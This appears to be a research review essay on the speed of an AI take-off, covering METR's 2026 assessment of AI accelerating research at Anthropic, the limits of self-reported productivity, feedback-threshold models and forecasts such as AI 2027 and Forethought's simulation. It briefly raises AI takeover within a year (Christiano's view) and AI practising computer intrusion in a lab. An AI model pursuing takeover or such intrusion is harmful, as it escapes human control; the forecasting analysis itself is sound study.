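Narayanan and Kapoor took a stronger position the year before, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expected AI to transform the economy over decades and rejected fast take-off scenarios altogether. They described four stages, each with its own speed limit: inventing an AI method, building products with it, people deciding to use those products, and the wider changes in work and law that follow. In August 2024, for example, 40% of American adults were using generative AI,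 but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. O'Reilly quotes Narayanan as saying that recursive self-improvement would follow the same pattern.

A slow economy would delay the take-off only if AI needed to work in slow-moving industries to become more capable. Narayanan argues in a set of slides that it does. He says AI has finished learning from the internet and must now learn by doing, so slow adoption also slows innovation.

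People who expect a fast take-off reply that AI research doesn't need customers. Developers already have the code, the chips and most of the tests, so AI could improve a great deal before the rest of the economy adjusts to the previous version. Some also expect skills to carry over between fields. *Lab vs. Life* mentions the suggestion that a superhuman AI programmer would have learned to plan and organise its work so well that it would need little feedback in other fields.

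*the real ai deploys itself* goes further, arguing that the need for real-world experience, slow-moving businesses and regulation will hold back the AI of the foreseeable future but not "the real AI". People had to work out how to use previous technologies, whereas a sufficiently capable AI could work out how to use itself. That may well be true of an AI that is already extremely capable, but Reed's objection is that AI might not get that far without real-world practice.

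The reply is most convincing for a take-off in AI research and other checkable work, which could happen largely inside a data centre. It is much less convincing for a take-off that ends with AI outperforming people at nearly everything, because that includes many jobs in which results arrive slowly. But an AI could be dangerous without being good at nearly everything. For example, an attempt to break into a computer system succeeds or fails quickly, so an AI could practise this millions of times in a laboratory.

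## Is AI already speeding up AI research, and by how much?

AI is probably already speeding up research at the leading developers. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, whose models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before, and AI seems to be responsible for most of the difference. A doubled pace is still much slower than a hard take-off. It could be the start of one or level off, and Anthropic has withheld much of the evidence that would help outsiders tell which.

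### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was accelerating the company's research. METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The team studied test scores for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

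METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR said the estimate was highly uncertain and that it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

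When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than other developers do, in which case the other developers' scores are a poor guide to Anthropic's progress.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the scores of newer internal models rule out the possibility that ability jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and then kept improving at the old rate. He points out that someone who saw only the public models could still argue for that.

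METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace of improvement has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one. AI would then be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2 divided by 1.2).

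METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the central parts of model training on its own, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, which are among the things outsiders most need to estimate the length of a take-off. Readers know that METR saw no obvious bottleneck, for example, but not whether Anthropic's researchers were short of chips for experiments.

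METR had seen the withheld evidence, so its judgement deserves more weight than an outsider's guess. But METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them. METR also disclosed a possible conflict of interest, because one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

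Anthropic's statements about this speedup were more cautious in public than in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, and added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

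Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace of AI research that is plausibly due to AI as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

The acceleration was larger than many forecasters had expected. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. That is a reason to distrust forecasts that AI will have little effect on research, but it doesn't make METR's figure more precise. METR warned that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration. It also said that Anthropic's models now score so high on existing tests that there is little room left to measure improvement.

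### Other measures of AI's contribution

Companies have published many other figures, but most of them measure activity, spending or opinions instead of progress. The figures in the next table come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Cunningham and colleagues, Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) and Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

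| Measure | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Code that each Anthropic engineer adds per day | 8 times the 2021–2024 level by the second quarter of 2026 | Lines of code, whatever their value |
| Anthropic staff's estimate of their own uplift, spring 2026 | About 4 times | Opinion |
| Informal estimates by Anthropic staff, autumn 2026 | About 12 times | Opinion |
| Share of OpenAI's research compute that runs AI for internal coding | Up 100-fold in six months | An input |
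| OpenAI research tasks of two to four hours that agents finish without help | 46% | Success on tasks of one length |
| Research decisions in which Claude beat Anthropic's researchers | 64% in April 2026, against 50% for models released in 2025 | Judgement about single decisions |

The 100-fold rise shows that OpenAI's researchers find agents worth running, but it doesn't measure how much progress the agents produce. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that AI research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress would probably not keep up with the company's figures for agent use. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

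Success rates are more relevant to the speed-up, but they vary a lot between tasks. Besides the 46%, Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in the software that runs finished models. A researcher whose agent can watch a training run overnight saves time, but still has to do, or at least supervise, most of the difficult programming.

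In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) says he thinks such figures discredit forecasts based on standard tests. He compares two estimates of the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, one on METR's scale and one implied by companies' internal data. For the same models, the METR-based estimate was 33 times as long as the one from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one from Google's. For the best model of September 2026, the METR-based method gives 26.7 hours, while Naam's central estimate from OpenAI's data is about 12 minutes.

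That gap is large, but it may exaggerate how weak the agents are. Researchers give agents vague and sometimes impossible requests. If more than a fifth of the tasks at some length are impossible, even a perfect AI will succeed at less than 80% of them. An agent that fails half the time can also save a lot of work if its failures waste little time and are easy to spot. So Naam's comparison is good evidence against treating test results as a measure of independent research, but weaker evidence that AI isn't speeding research up.

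### Why eight times the code isn't eight times the research

Anthropic itself calls the eightfold rise in code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, worked out what the rise might imply if researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else. Kwa's simplest model multiplies the amount of coding by the amount of other work, each raised to the power of its share of the time. An eightfold rise in code therefore makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive.

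The estimated uplift depends little on how well code substitutes for other work, staying between about 2.75 and 2.9 across the values Kwa considers most relevant. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will soon move their time to other work, so AI must have made coding enormously faster for the total amount of code to rise eightfold. If it is a good substitute, they will spend more time coding, so a smaller speed-up is enough.

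Research also needs compute. Kwa uses a rough formula from Greenblatt in which the pace of research rises with labour to the power 0.55 and with compute to the power 0.45. With no extra compute, an uplift of 2.8 for researchers makes research overall only 1.8 times as fast. Writing eight times as much code therefore less than doubles the pace of research, even if every new line is as useful as the old ones.

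Many of the new lines are probably less useful. AI can take more lines to do the same job, and people ask it for programs they would never have written by hand. METR staff, for example, have used it to chart how all the tasks in a project depend on one another. In an earlier METR trial, developers who could use AI wrote about 1.8 times as many lines per task. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold rise by 1.8 gives a 4.4-fold rise. With that figure, researcher uplift is between 1.8 and 2.1 in a version of the model where AI helps less with high-stakes code.

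But AI surely helps with some work besides coding. If it made researchers 1.3 times as productive in the rest of their job, the original estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa's best guess for coding agents alone is about 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions.

### How far to trust people's own estimates

The earlier trial is also the best reason to be careful with self-reports. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced software developers work on real tasks and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. METR (2025) reports that tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. The developers had estimated a gain of about 20%, so they were wrong by about 40 percentage points.

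The trial shows that experienced people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds work up or slows it down. It doesn't show that AI slows developers down now, because METR tested the far weaker tools of early 2025 in one particular setting. Kwa explains that the trial has become difficult to repeat because many developers are no longer willing to do a random half of their tasks without AI.

METR has partly had to rely on surveys. Between February and April 2026, it asked 349 technical workers how AI affected the speed and value of their work (METR, 2026). The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI, but creating only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question's wording. The difference makes sense, because someone who uses AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of two days has saved a lot of time on something that may not matter much.

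Even the answers about value may be too high. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

Anthropic's fourfold figure comes from a poll of about 130 people on the company's internal chat. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of the sample size, the wording and people's poor record at answering such questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, read literally, the figure means Anthropic would value its AI as much as having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, whether coding, thinking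 or in meetings. It considers this very unlikely.

The document that reported the fourfold figure also said that AI was still well short of doubling the overall pace of progress, so Anthropic apparently did not take the figure to mean that research was four times as fast either.

### Why abilities are becoming harder to measure

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, also seems to be reaching its limits. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated it on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones.

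Longer tasks are harder to use because METR has to know how long people need for each one. It can afford to pay several experts to work on a task for an afternoon but not for months, so it has to estimate more of the times. Errors in those estimates cause errors in the time horizon.

Open-ended tasks need experts to mark them, and experts disagree. In one of METR's new tasks, models had to design tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

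These results limit what we can conclude from the Anthropic assessment, because its doubled pace applies to well-specified tasks. AI's judgement may be improving more slowly. Claude's 64% success rate against Anthropic's researchers suggests that its judgement is improving too, but choosing well at one point in a project is easier than directing the whole project.

### How strong the feedback has to be

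AI can double the pace of research without starting a take-off. By the rough calibration of Cunningham and colleagues, progress sustains its own acceleration only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes research at least 15% more productive, and the actual gain has been about 9%. Both numbers come from a condition that multiplies three quantities:

(return to research) × (rise in research effort per point) × (points per unit of efficiency) > 1

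The return to research, r, was set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had each been growing about threefold a year.

The last quantity comes from comparing models' scores with the compute used to train them. Each 2.7-fold increase in compute is associated with a score about 6.5 points higher, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. Each additional point therefore takes roughly 15% more effective compute.

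If r is 1, maintaining the pace of progress after a 15% rise in efficiency takes 15% more research effort. A new model that scores one point higher than the last must therefore raise research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores about one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so progress would sustain its own acceleration if switching to the newer model made Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

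To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues started with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its first coding agent. Studies at the time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff had since reported the fourfold uplift. Productivity would have to rise by about 9% per point, compounded, to quadruple over 16 points.

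The gap between 9% and the 15% threshold is less certain than it looks, because the threshold depends on r. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, which was the guess in Epoch AI's article, while research inputs grow threefold, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. But if research inputs have recently been growing fivefold a year, perhaps because developers run many more agents, r is 0.7 and the threshold rises to about 23%.

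The 9% is probably too high as an average, since it relies on self-reports and treats uplift for staff as uplift for research as a whole. If labour counts for only half of research effort, a fourfold uplift for staff comes to 4.4% per point. But the 9% could be too low for the next point, whose effect determines whether progress accelerates, because an average over 16 points hides any recent increase.

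### Does METR's finding change the result?

Feedback below the threshold can still double the pace of progress, so a doubled pace doesn't prove that the threshold has been passed. Suppose the feedback is half as strong as the threshold requires. Each unit of progress from new staff and chips then leads to another half unit through better AI, which leads to a quarter, and so on, for a total of two units. As long as staff and chips keep growing at their usual rate, progress settles at twice its old pace.

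In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, half the necessary strength corresponds to 7.7% per point. If AI accounts for only 80% of the acceleration, about 6% is enough to reach that level. Their own estimate of 9% would eventually raise the pace to about 2.4 times the old one. METR's finding therefore fits their conclusion rather well.

METR's figure of 1.9 also fits stronger feedback that has not yet had its full effect. If feedback exactly at the threshold began in October 2025, while research inputs kept growing threefold a year and training compute 4.5-fold, progress over the first year would average between 1.6 and 2.6 times its old pace. That range, which includes METR's figure, comes from values of λ (how much adding researchers speeds up progress) between 0.6 and 1. One year of scores isn't enough to show whether the pace is levelling off or still climbing.

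### Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence within a year

The day after METR published the assessment, Cotra called it the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. The subtitle of Cotra's article gives the reason: "If acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". Cotra works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment or see the unredacted version.

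Allowing for some uncertainty, Cotra estimates that AI would have to multiply researchers' labour four- to ninefold for overall progress to double. Researchers improve algorithms, but progress also comes from growing training compute, which AI hasn't accelerated. Algorithms would therefore have to improve more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments, and if the two matter equally, the increase in labour has to be the square of that speed-up.

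Easy ideas also run out faster when research speeds up, so uplift must keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore guesses that uplift is now about tenfold, which she notes is surprisingly close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report. A tenfold uplift would mean that every researcher could do everything, including thinking, reading and writing, ten times as fast, which would help much more than hiring nine extra people for each of them.

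The tenfold figure depends heavily on METR's uncertain estimate. The next table applies Cotra's method to other values, without the allowance for ideas getting harder to find.

| Overall pace, compared with the old one | Speed at which better algorithms arrive | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 1.6 to 1.8 times | 2.6 to 3.2 times |
| 2 times | 2.5 to 3 times | 6 to 9 times |
| 3 times | 4 to 5 times | 16 to 25 times |
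| 4 times | 5.5 to 7 times | 30 to 49 times |

If the true acceleration is 1.4, METR's figure for all developers, researchers need an uplift of only about three, close to what Kwa inferred from the amount of code. The agreement between the estimates of ten and twelve is therefore weaker support than it seems, especially because people in METR's trial badly misjudged their own speed.

Even a tenfold uplift would not put the feedback clearly above the threshold. If it applied to all research effort, it would average 15.5% per point over the same 16 points, which is just enough. But Cotra's method gives labour only half the weight, which lowers the average to about 7.5%. Anthropic's staff were also using internal models that probably score well above Opus 4.8. If those models are another eight points ahead, the average falls to about 5%.

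Cotra's extrapolation applies only if a faster pace of research leads to a still faster one. By Cotra's method, going from two to four times the old pace requires about five times researchers' current labour uplift. Staff estimates of that uplift rose from fourfold to twelvefold in roughly seven months, though the two figures come from different kinds of survey. At that rate, a fivefold rise would take about ten months.

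How far AI would get in a year depends on how quickly the pace keeps doubling.

| What happens to the pace, starting at twice the old one | Progress in 12 months, in years at the old pace |
|---|---|
| It stays the same | 2 |
| It doubles every ten months | 3.1 |
| It doubles every six months | 4.3 |
| It doubles after six months, then after three, then 1.5, and so on | No limit |

If the pace doubles every ten months, Anthropic would make about three years' worth of progress in the next 12 months, compared with two years' worth in the last 12. That would produce superintelligence within a year only if it were no more than about three years away at the old pace. Otherwise, each doubling would have to come sooner than the last, which is possible, but nothing in the published data shows it happening. Superintelligence within a year therefore looks like the fast end of what the evidence allows.

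Compounding also requires that a shortage of chips doesn't hold research back. Cotra's formula sets no upper limit on what extra labour can achieve, which corresponds to σ = 1. If σ were 0.5, extra labour could at most roughly double the research effort, and Anthropic would already have had most of that benefit. METR found no obvious bottleneck, which is evidence against so low a limit, but Anthropic removed the details that others would need to check this.

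Anthropic's scores over the coming year should be more informative than the past year's. If staff and chips keep growing at about their present rates, feedback as strong as Cunningham and colleagues estimated would leave progress at two to two and a half times its old pace. If progress instead passes three and then four times the old pace, the feedback is probably stronger than they estimated.

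## What lengths do current models and forecasters give?

Most current forecasts put the length of a take-off between a few months and several years. They come from simulations, surveys or personal judgement, and they rarely use the same start and end points. The newest forecasts mostly give dates by which particular kinds of AI will exist, so readers have to calculate the length from those dates.

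### Forethought's simulation

Davidson and Houlden built Forethought's simulation of a software intelligence explosion, released in August 2025. The simulation begins when AI takes over all AI research. Each run draws three numbers at random: the initial speed-up in software progress (2 to 32 times), the starting value of r (0.4 to 3.6), and the distance to the limits of software (6 to 16 orders of magnitude). The results are in years of AI progress at the recent pace.

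| Amount of progress | Chance of it within a year | Chance of it within four months |
|---|---|---|
| Three years or more | About 60% | About 40% |
| Ten years or more | About 20% | About 10% |

By these figures, the median time for three years of progress is between four months and a year. Three years is roughly the gap between GPT-2, an early language model, and the first ChatGPT, and also between ChatGPT and o3, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models. Forethought attributes half of that progress to extra chips. Without extra chips, all of it has to come from software, so three years of overall progress requires six years' worth of software progress.

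Forethought's estimate of the initial speed-up depends on very few people. It imagines replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times as much labour. Five AI researchers guessed that this would speed up AI progress by between 2 and 20 times, with an average of 5. When they estimated the separate sources of the speed-up, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the average rose to 14. Forethought doubles these averages, to 10 and 28, to get the speed-up in software alone. Its own median estimate is 8, which is lower than both.

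A simulation can make guesses like these look more precise than they are. Davidson and Houlden write that the exact numbers are "obviously not to be trusted". They describe their model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and warn that its inputs are massively uncertain, especially how far software is from its limits.

Forethought counts each order of magnitude of efficiency as about a year of progress, so a run whose efficiency limit is only eight orders of magnitude away can't produce ten years of progress, however fast the AI works. This rules out ten years of progress in roughly 40–50% of the runs. It rules out 30 years in every run, because the limit is never more than 16 orders of magnitude away. Davidson and Houlden's conclusion that progress won't be 30 times as fast, averaged over a year, without a major change in how people build AI therefore follows from the range they chose for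 the limit.

The simulation is still useful because readers can see which guess each result depends on and substitute their own. Forethought also ran versions in which developers must retrain their models or AI takes over research gradually, and the broad result was the same. Other researchers reject its inputs. Erdil and Barnett doubt that a software intelligence explosion would produce more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress, or about one year's worth by Forethought's conversion.

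### AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a detailed story in which AI goes from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. The *Takeoff Forecast* behind the story estimates how many years people would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI, and how much AI would speed up the work.

| Milestone | Median forecast | Date in the story | Speed-up of AI research | Human work needed to reach the next milestone (80% range) |
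|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | August 2027 | 25 times | 19 years (2.3 to 380) |
| Superintelligent AI researcher, vastly better than the best person | November 2027 | November 2027 | 250 times | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) |
| Superintelligence | April 2028 | December 2027 | 2,000 times | – |

The speed-up in AI research grows from 25 to 250 times as AI does the 19 years of human work. If it grows smoothly, that work takes about three and a half months, compared with nine months at a constant 25 times. The shorter figure roughly matches the dates in the table. With smooth growth, the next 95 years of work take just under two months. The median forecast for that step is longer, at five months, probably because the work could prove much harder than expected.

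Each doubling in this forecast takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before. The forecasters had little evidence for such strong feedback. The range for the last step, from 2.4 years to a million years, is so wide that it suggests nobody knows how hard that step is.

Sceptics of AI 2027 argue that a take-off would last decades, because a shortage of chips would slow research while factories and regulations slowed automation. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* gives the project's reply. About half of recent AI progress came from better algorithms, so if algorithms improved ten times as fast on the same chips, AI as a whole would still improve about five times as fast, and ten years of progress would take two. The reply assumes that algorithms can improve ten times as fast without more chips for experiments, which the sceptics dispute.

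From the start, not everyone involved in AI 2027 considered its story a typical forecast. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the story's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggests thinking of it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. Forethought's simulation gives a similar result, with about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than AI 2027's median scenario.

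Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. If everything continued at that rate, the take-off would last from late 2027 to mid-2029, or about a year and a half instead of the predicted year. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had raised the 65% figure to between 70% and 90%. This extrapolation is crude, though, because the pace before AI takes over research is weak evidence of how strong the feedback will be afterwards.

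Naam finds a much larger gap in the length of tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time. In AI 2027's story, these tasks are more than 110 times as long as internal data from OpenAI and Google imply.

### From AI 2027 to the AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the project replaced its old method, which started from guesses about how long people would need for each step, with the AI Futures Model. The new model weighs improvements in AI's research taste against the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

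When research taste alone improves, each doubling takes a median of 1.2 times as long as the last, and doublings get shorter in only 38% of the runs. In a typical run, then, better research taste can no longer sustain an explosion by itself. The change from 0.7 to 1.2 can stretch twenty doublings from months to many years, though a take-off in the model needn't last that long, because the developer also keeps buying chips.

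The project also moved its median date for full automation of coding three to five years later, largely because it now expected less help from AI that could do only part of the work. The forecasters said they had changed their minds more because of better modelling than because of new evidence about AI. That is a reason to be cautious about both versions, since the next improvement to the model could change the results just as much.

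With Lifland's inputs, the model gave a 26% chance that AI would go from automated coder to superintelligence within a year and a 43% chance within three years. Lifland's own estimates were 30% and 60%. He put the three-year figure well above the model's because the model leaves out how AI could help design and make chips and automate the wider economy, which could revive a stalled take-off. He also thought developers with vast amounts of AI labour would switch to research that needs fewer experiments.

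That left a 40% chance that the transition to superintelligence would take more than three years or never happen. Kokotajlo considered the model the best available, but trusted its forecasts of a take-off's speed less than its forecasts of when one would start.

In the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, Halstead limited very slow take-offs as well as very fast ones. He gave each simulated take-off a maximum length, with equal chances of two years, five years, ten years or no maximum. A run that would have lasted 20 years therefore had a 75% chance of ending within ten. Like Lifland, he was allowing for AI that helps to produce chips. He measured take-off up to AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which the project calls top-expert-dominating AI. This is a lower threshold than superintelligence.

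### The November 2026 update

METR's assessment of Anthropic implied a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI, which surprised the forecasters. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive forecast by Lifland and colleagues had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors revised their forecasts quickly. In August Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By 10 November they all thought one would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave top-expert-dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

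The update uses several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's contribution per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
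| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only the runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. Several rely on about a year of data from one company, and two depend on what its staff say about their own productivity. The trend in automation is also very steep and covers a short period. Anthropic reported that AI completed 26% of its internal AI research work in August with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

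The February date is the most doubtful. The forecasters got it by keeping only the rare runs that had predicted the speed-up. Those runs may have been right because their assumptions were right, or by chance. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later. They say they could not reach strong conclusions about why the original model had gone wrong.

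They estimate that AI's contribution to research is now five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August, however, progress on most other measures was behind the scenario.

The update mainly gives dates, but these also bear on the length of a take-off. No superhuman AI researcher existed on 10 November 2026, so if top-expert-dominating AI arrives before 2028, the gap between the two must be less than 14 months. The forecasters must therefore give at least a 35–65% chance to a gap that short. ronbodkin reports the project's median for top-expert-dominating AI as July 2027, five months after the February 2027 date for the superhuman AI researcher. Subtracting one median from another gives only a rough estimate of the gap, especially if the medians come from different versions of the model.

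Tadepalli (2026) objects to this step in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. METR's evidence shows that AI is speeding up AI research, but not that an AI that is superhuman at AI research will soon be superhuman at everything else. People who expect slow progress mostly think this later stage is the difficult one, because developers would need data from other fields. METR's report gives people who already held that view no reason to abandon it.

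ronbodkin's variant of the model gives an idea of how much this might matter. In it, AI gets better at judging whether a result will be useful in practice only one-sixth as fast as it gets better at judging whether a small experiment will work at full scale. Top-expert-dominating AI then arrives in February 2029 instead of June 2027. The delay of 20 months is substantial, but it is modest for such a large change, because gains elsewhere keep compounding. The one-sixth is an assumption too, and a lower value would mean a longer delay.

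### Forecasters outside the models

In a small pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) surveyed eight people with AI forecasting experience and ten "superforecasters", who have excellent records at predicting world events. The main question was whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would require triple the pace.

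The experts gave a median chance of 20% and the superforecasters 8%. Both groups thought that improvements made after pretraining were the most likely to speed up, and that computing power was unlikely to expand much faster.

The groups then considered hypothetical discoveries. If AI beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts' median was almost unchanged at 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers altogether, the expert group thought the pace would probably triple. Some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

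The survey had 18 respondents, and their answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude. METR notes that the eight experts don't represent AI researchers in general. The survey dates from August 2025, before nearly all of the evidence for an acceleration at Anthropic.

*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (September 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as a period in which "years of AI progress are compressed into months or less", and urges governments to prepare for one. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who pioneered the neural networks behind modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The paper gives preliminary evidence that the feedback from AI speeding up AI research could overcome diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate.

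According to Dong Jing (2026), reporting for Wallstreetcn, the paper uses past data on three areas of AI research to estimate that r, the returns to research, is between about 1.2 and 1.9. If AI did all AI research and these returns held up, the pace of progress could rise tenfold in about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

The five weeks describe the pace at the end of the 18 months, not the length of a take-off. If the pace started at today's level and followed the growth equation with constant returns, AI would make about four years of progress in the 18 months. The same equation would reach infinity two months later, so the returns would have to fall around then. The calculation also assumes that chips don't become a bottleneck. It reasonably illustrates what r above 1 would mean, but the paper's famous names don't make the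 value of r more certain.

Christiano's latest view, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports it in *Quickly, There's No Time*, is that very rapid progress is likely very soon and that AI might take over within six to 12 months. He told Patel this in November, and he wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better. Mowshowitz's summary gives no probability.

This forecast is striking because Christiano spent years arguing that take-off would be slow. If such a takeover caused world output to double within a year, the take-off would be fast by his own test, since output hasn't come close to doubling in any recent four-year period.

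Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz thinks the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat under 50%. Unless there is a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He expects top-expert-dominating AI or superintelligence to follow quickly, but doesn't say how quickly.

### The forecasts compared

The next table brings these forecasts together. Where a forecaster gave only dates, the length is the time between them.

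| Forecast | Clock starts | Clock stops | Length | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, April 2025 | Superhuman AI researcher | Superintelligence | Nine months between median dates | None given for the length |
| Forethought, August 2025 | AI does all AI research | Three years of progress | Up to four months | 40% |
| | | | Up to a year | 60% |
| | AI does all AI research | Ten years of progress | Up to four months | 10% |
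| | | | Up to a year | 20% |
| METR's survey, August 2025 | Any date that leaves two years before 2029 | Effective compute has grown as much as in 2018–2024 | Two years | 20% (experts), 8% (superforecasters) |
| AI Futures Model with Lifland's inputs, December 2025 | Automated coder | Superintelligence | Up to a year | 26% |
| | | | Up to three years | 43% |
| Lifland's own view, December 2025 | Automated coder | Superintelligence | Up to a year | 30% |
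| | | | Up to three years | 60% |
| Hinton, Bengio and co-authors, September 2026 | AI does all AI research | Ten times today's pace | About 18 months | None given; assumes returns hold up |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Top-expert-dominating AI | Under 14 months | At least 35–65% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | November 2026 | Possible AI takeover | Six to 12 months | None given |
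| Patel, November 2026 | November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030 | Expected |

Some of the largest differences between forecasts come from different assumptions. Forethought puts the chance of a tripled pace at 60%, while the experts in METR's survey put it at 20%. But Forethought assumes that AI has already taken over AI research, and the experts also had to allow for the chance that this wouldn't happen in time. When they could assume that AI was able to replace human researchers, they too thought a tripled pace more likely than not.

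Forethought's and Lifland's forecasts also start from more similar AIs than it seems. Forethought describes its starting point as full automation, but the AI it has in mind is about as capable as AI 2027's superhuman coder, which is only somewhat stronger than Lifland's automated coder. The forecasts' end points are harder to compare. Forethought cites Greenblatt's estimate that six years of progress would make AI researchers a thousand times as numerous and four times as fast, with a lead over the best human expert about three times that expert's lead over a typical expert.

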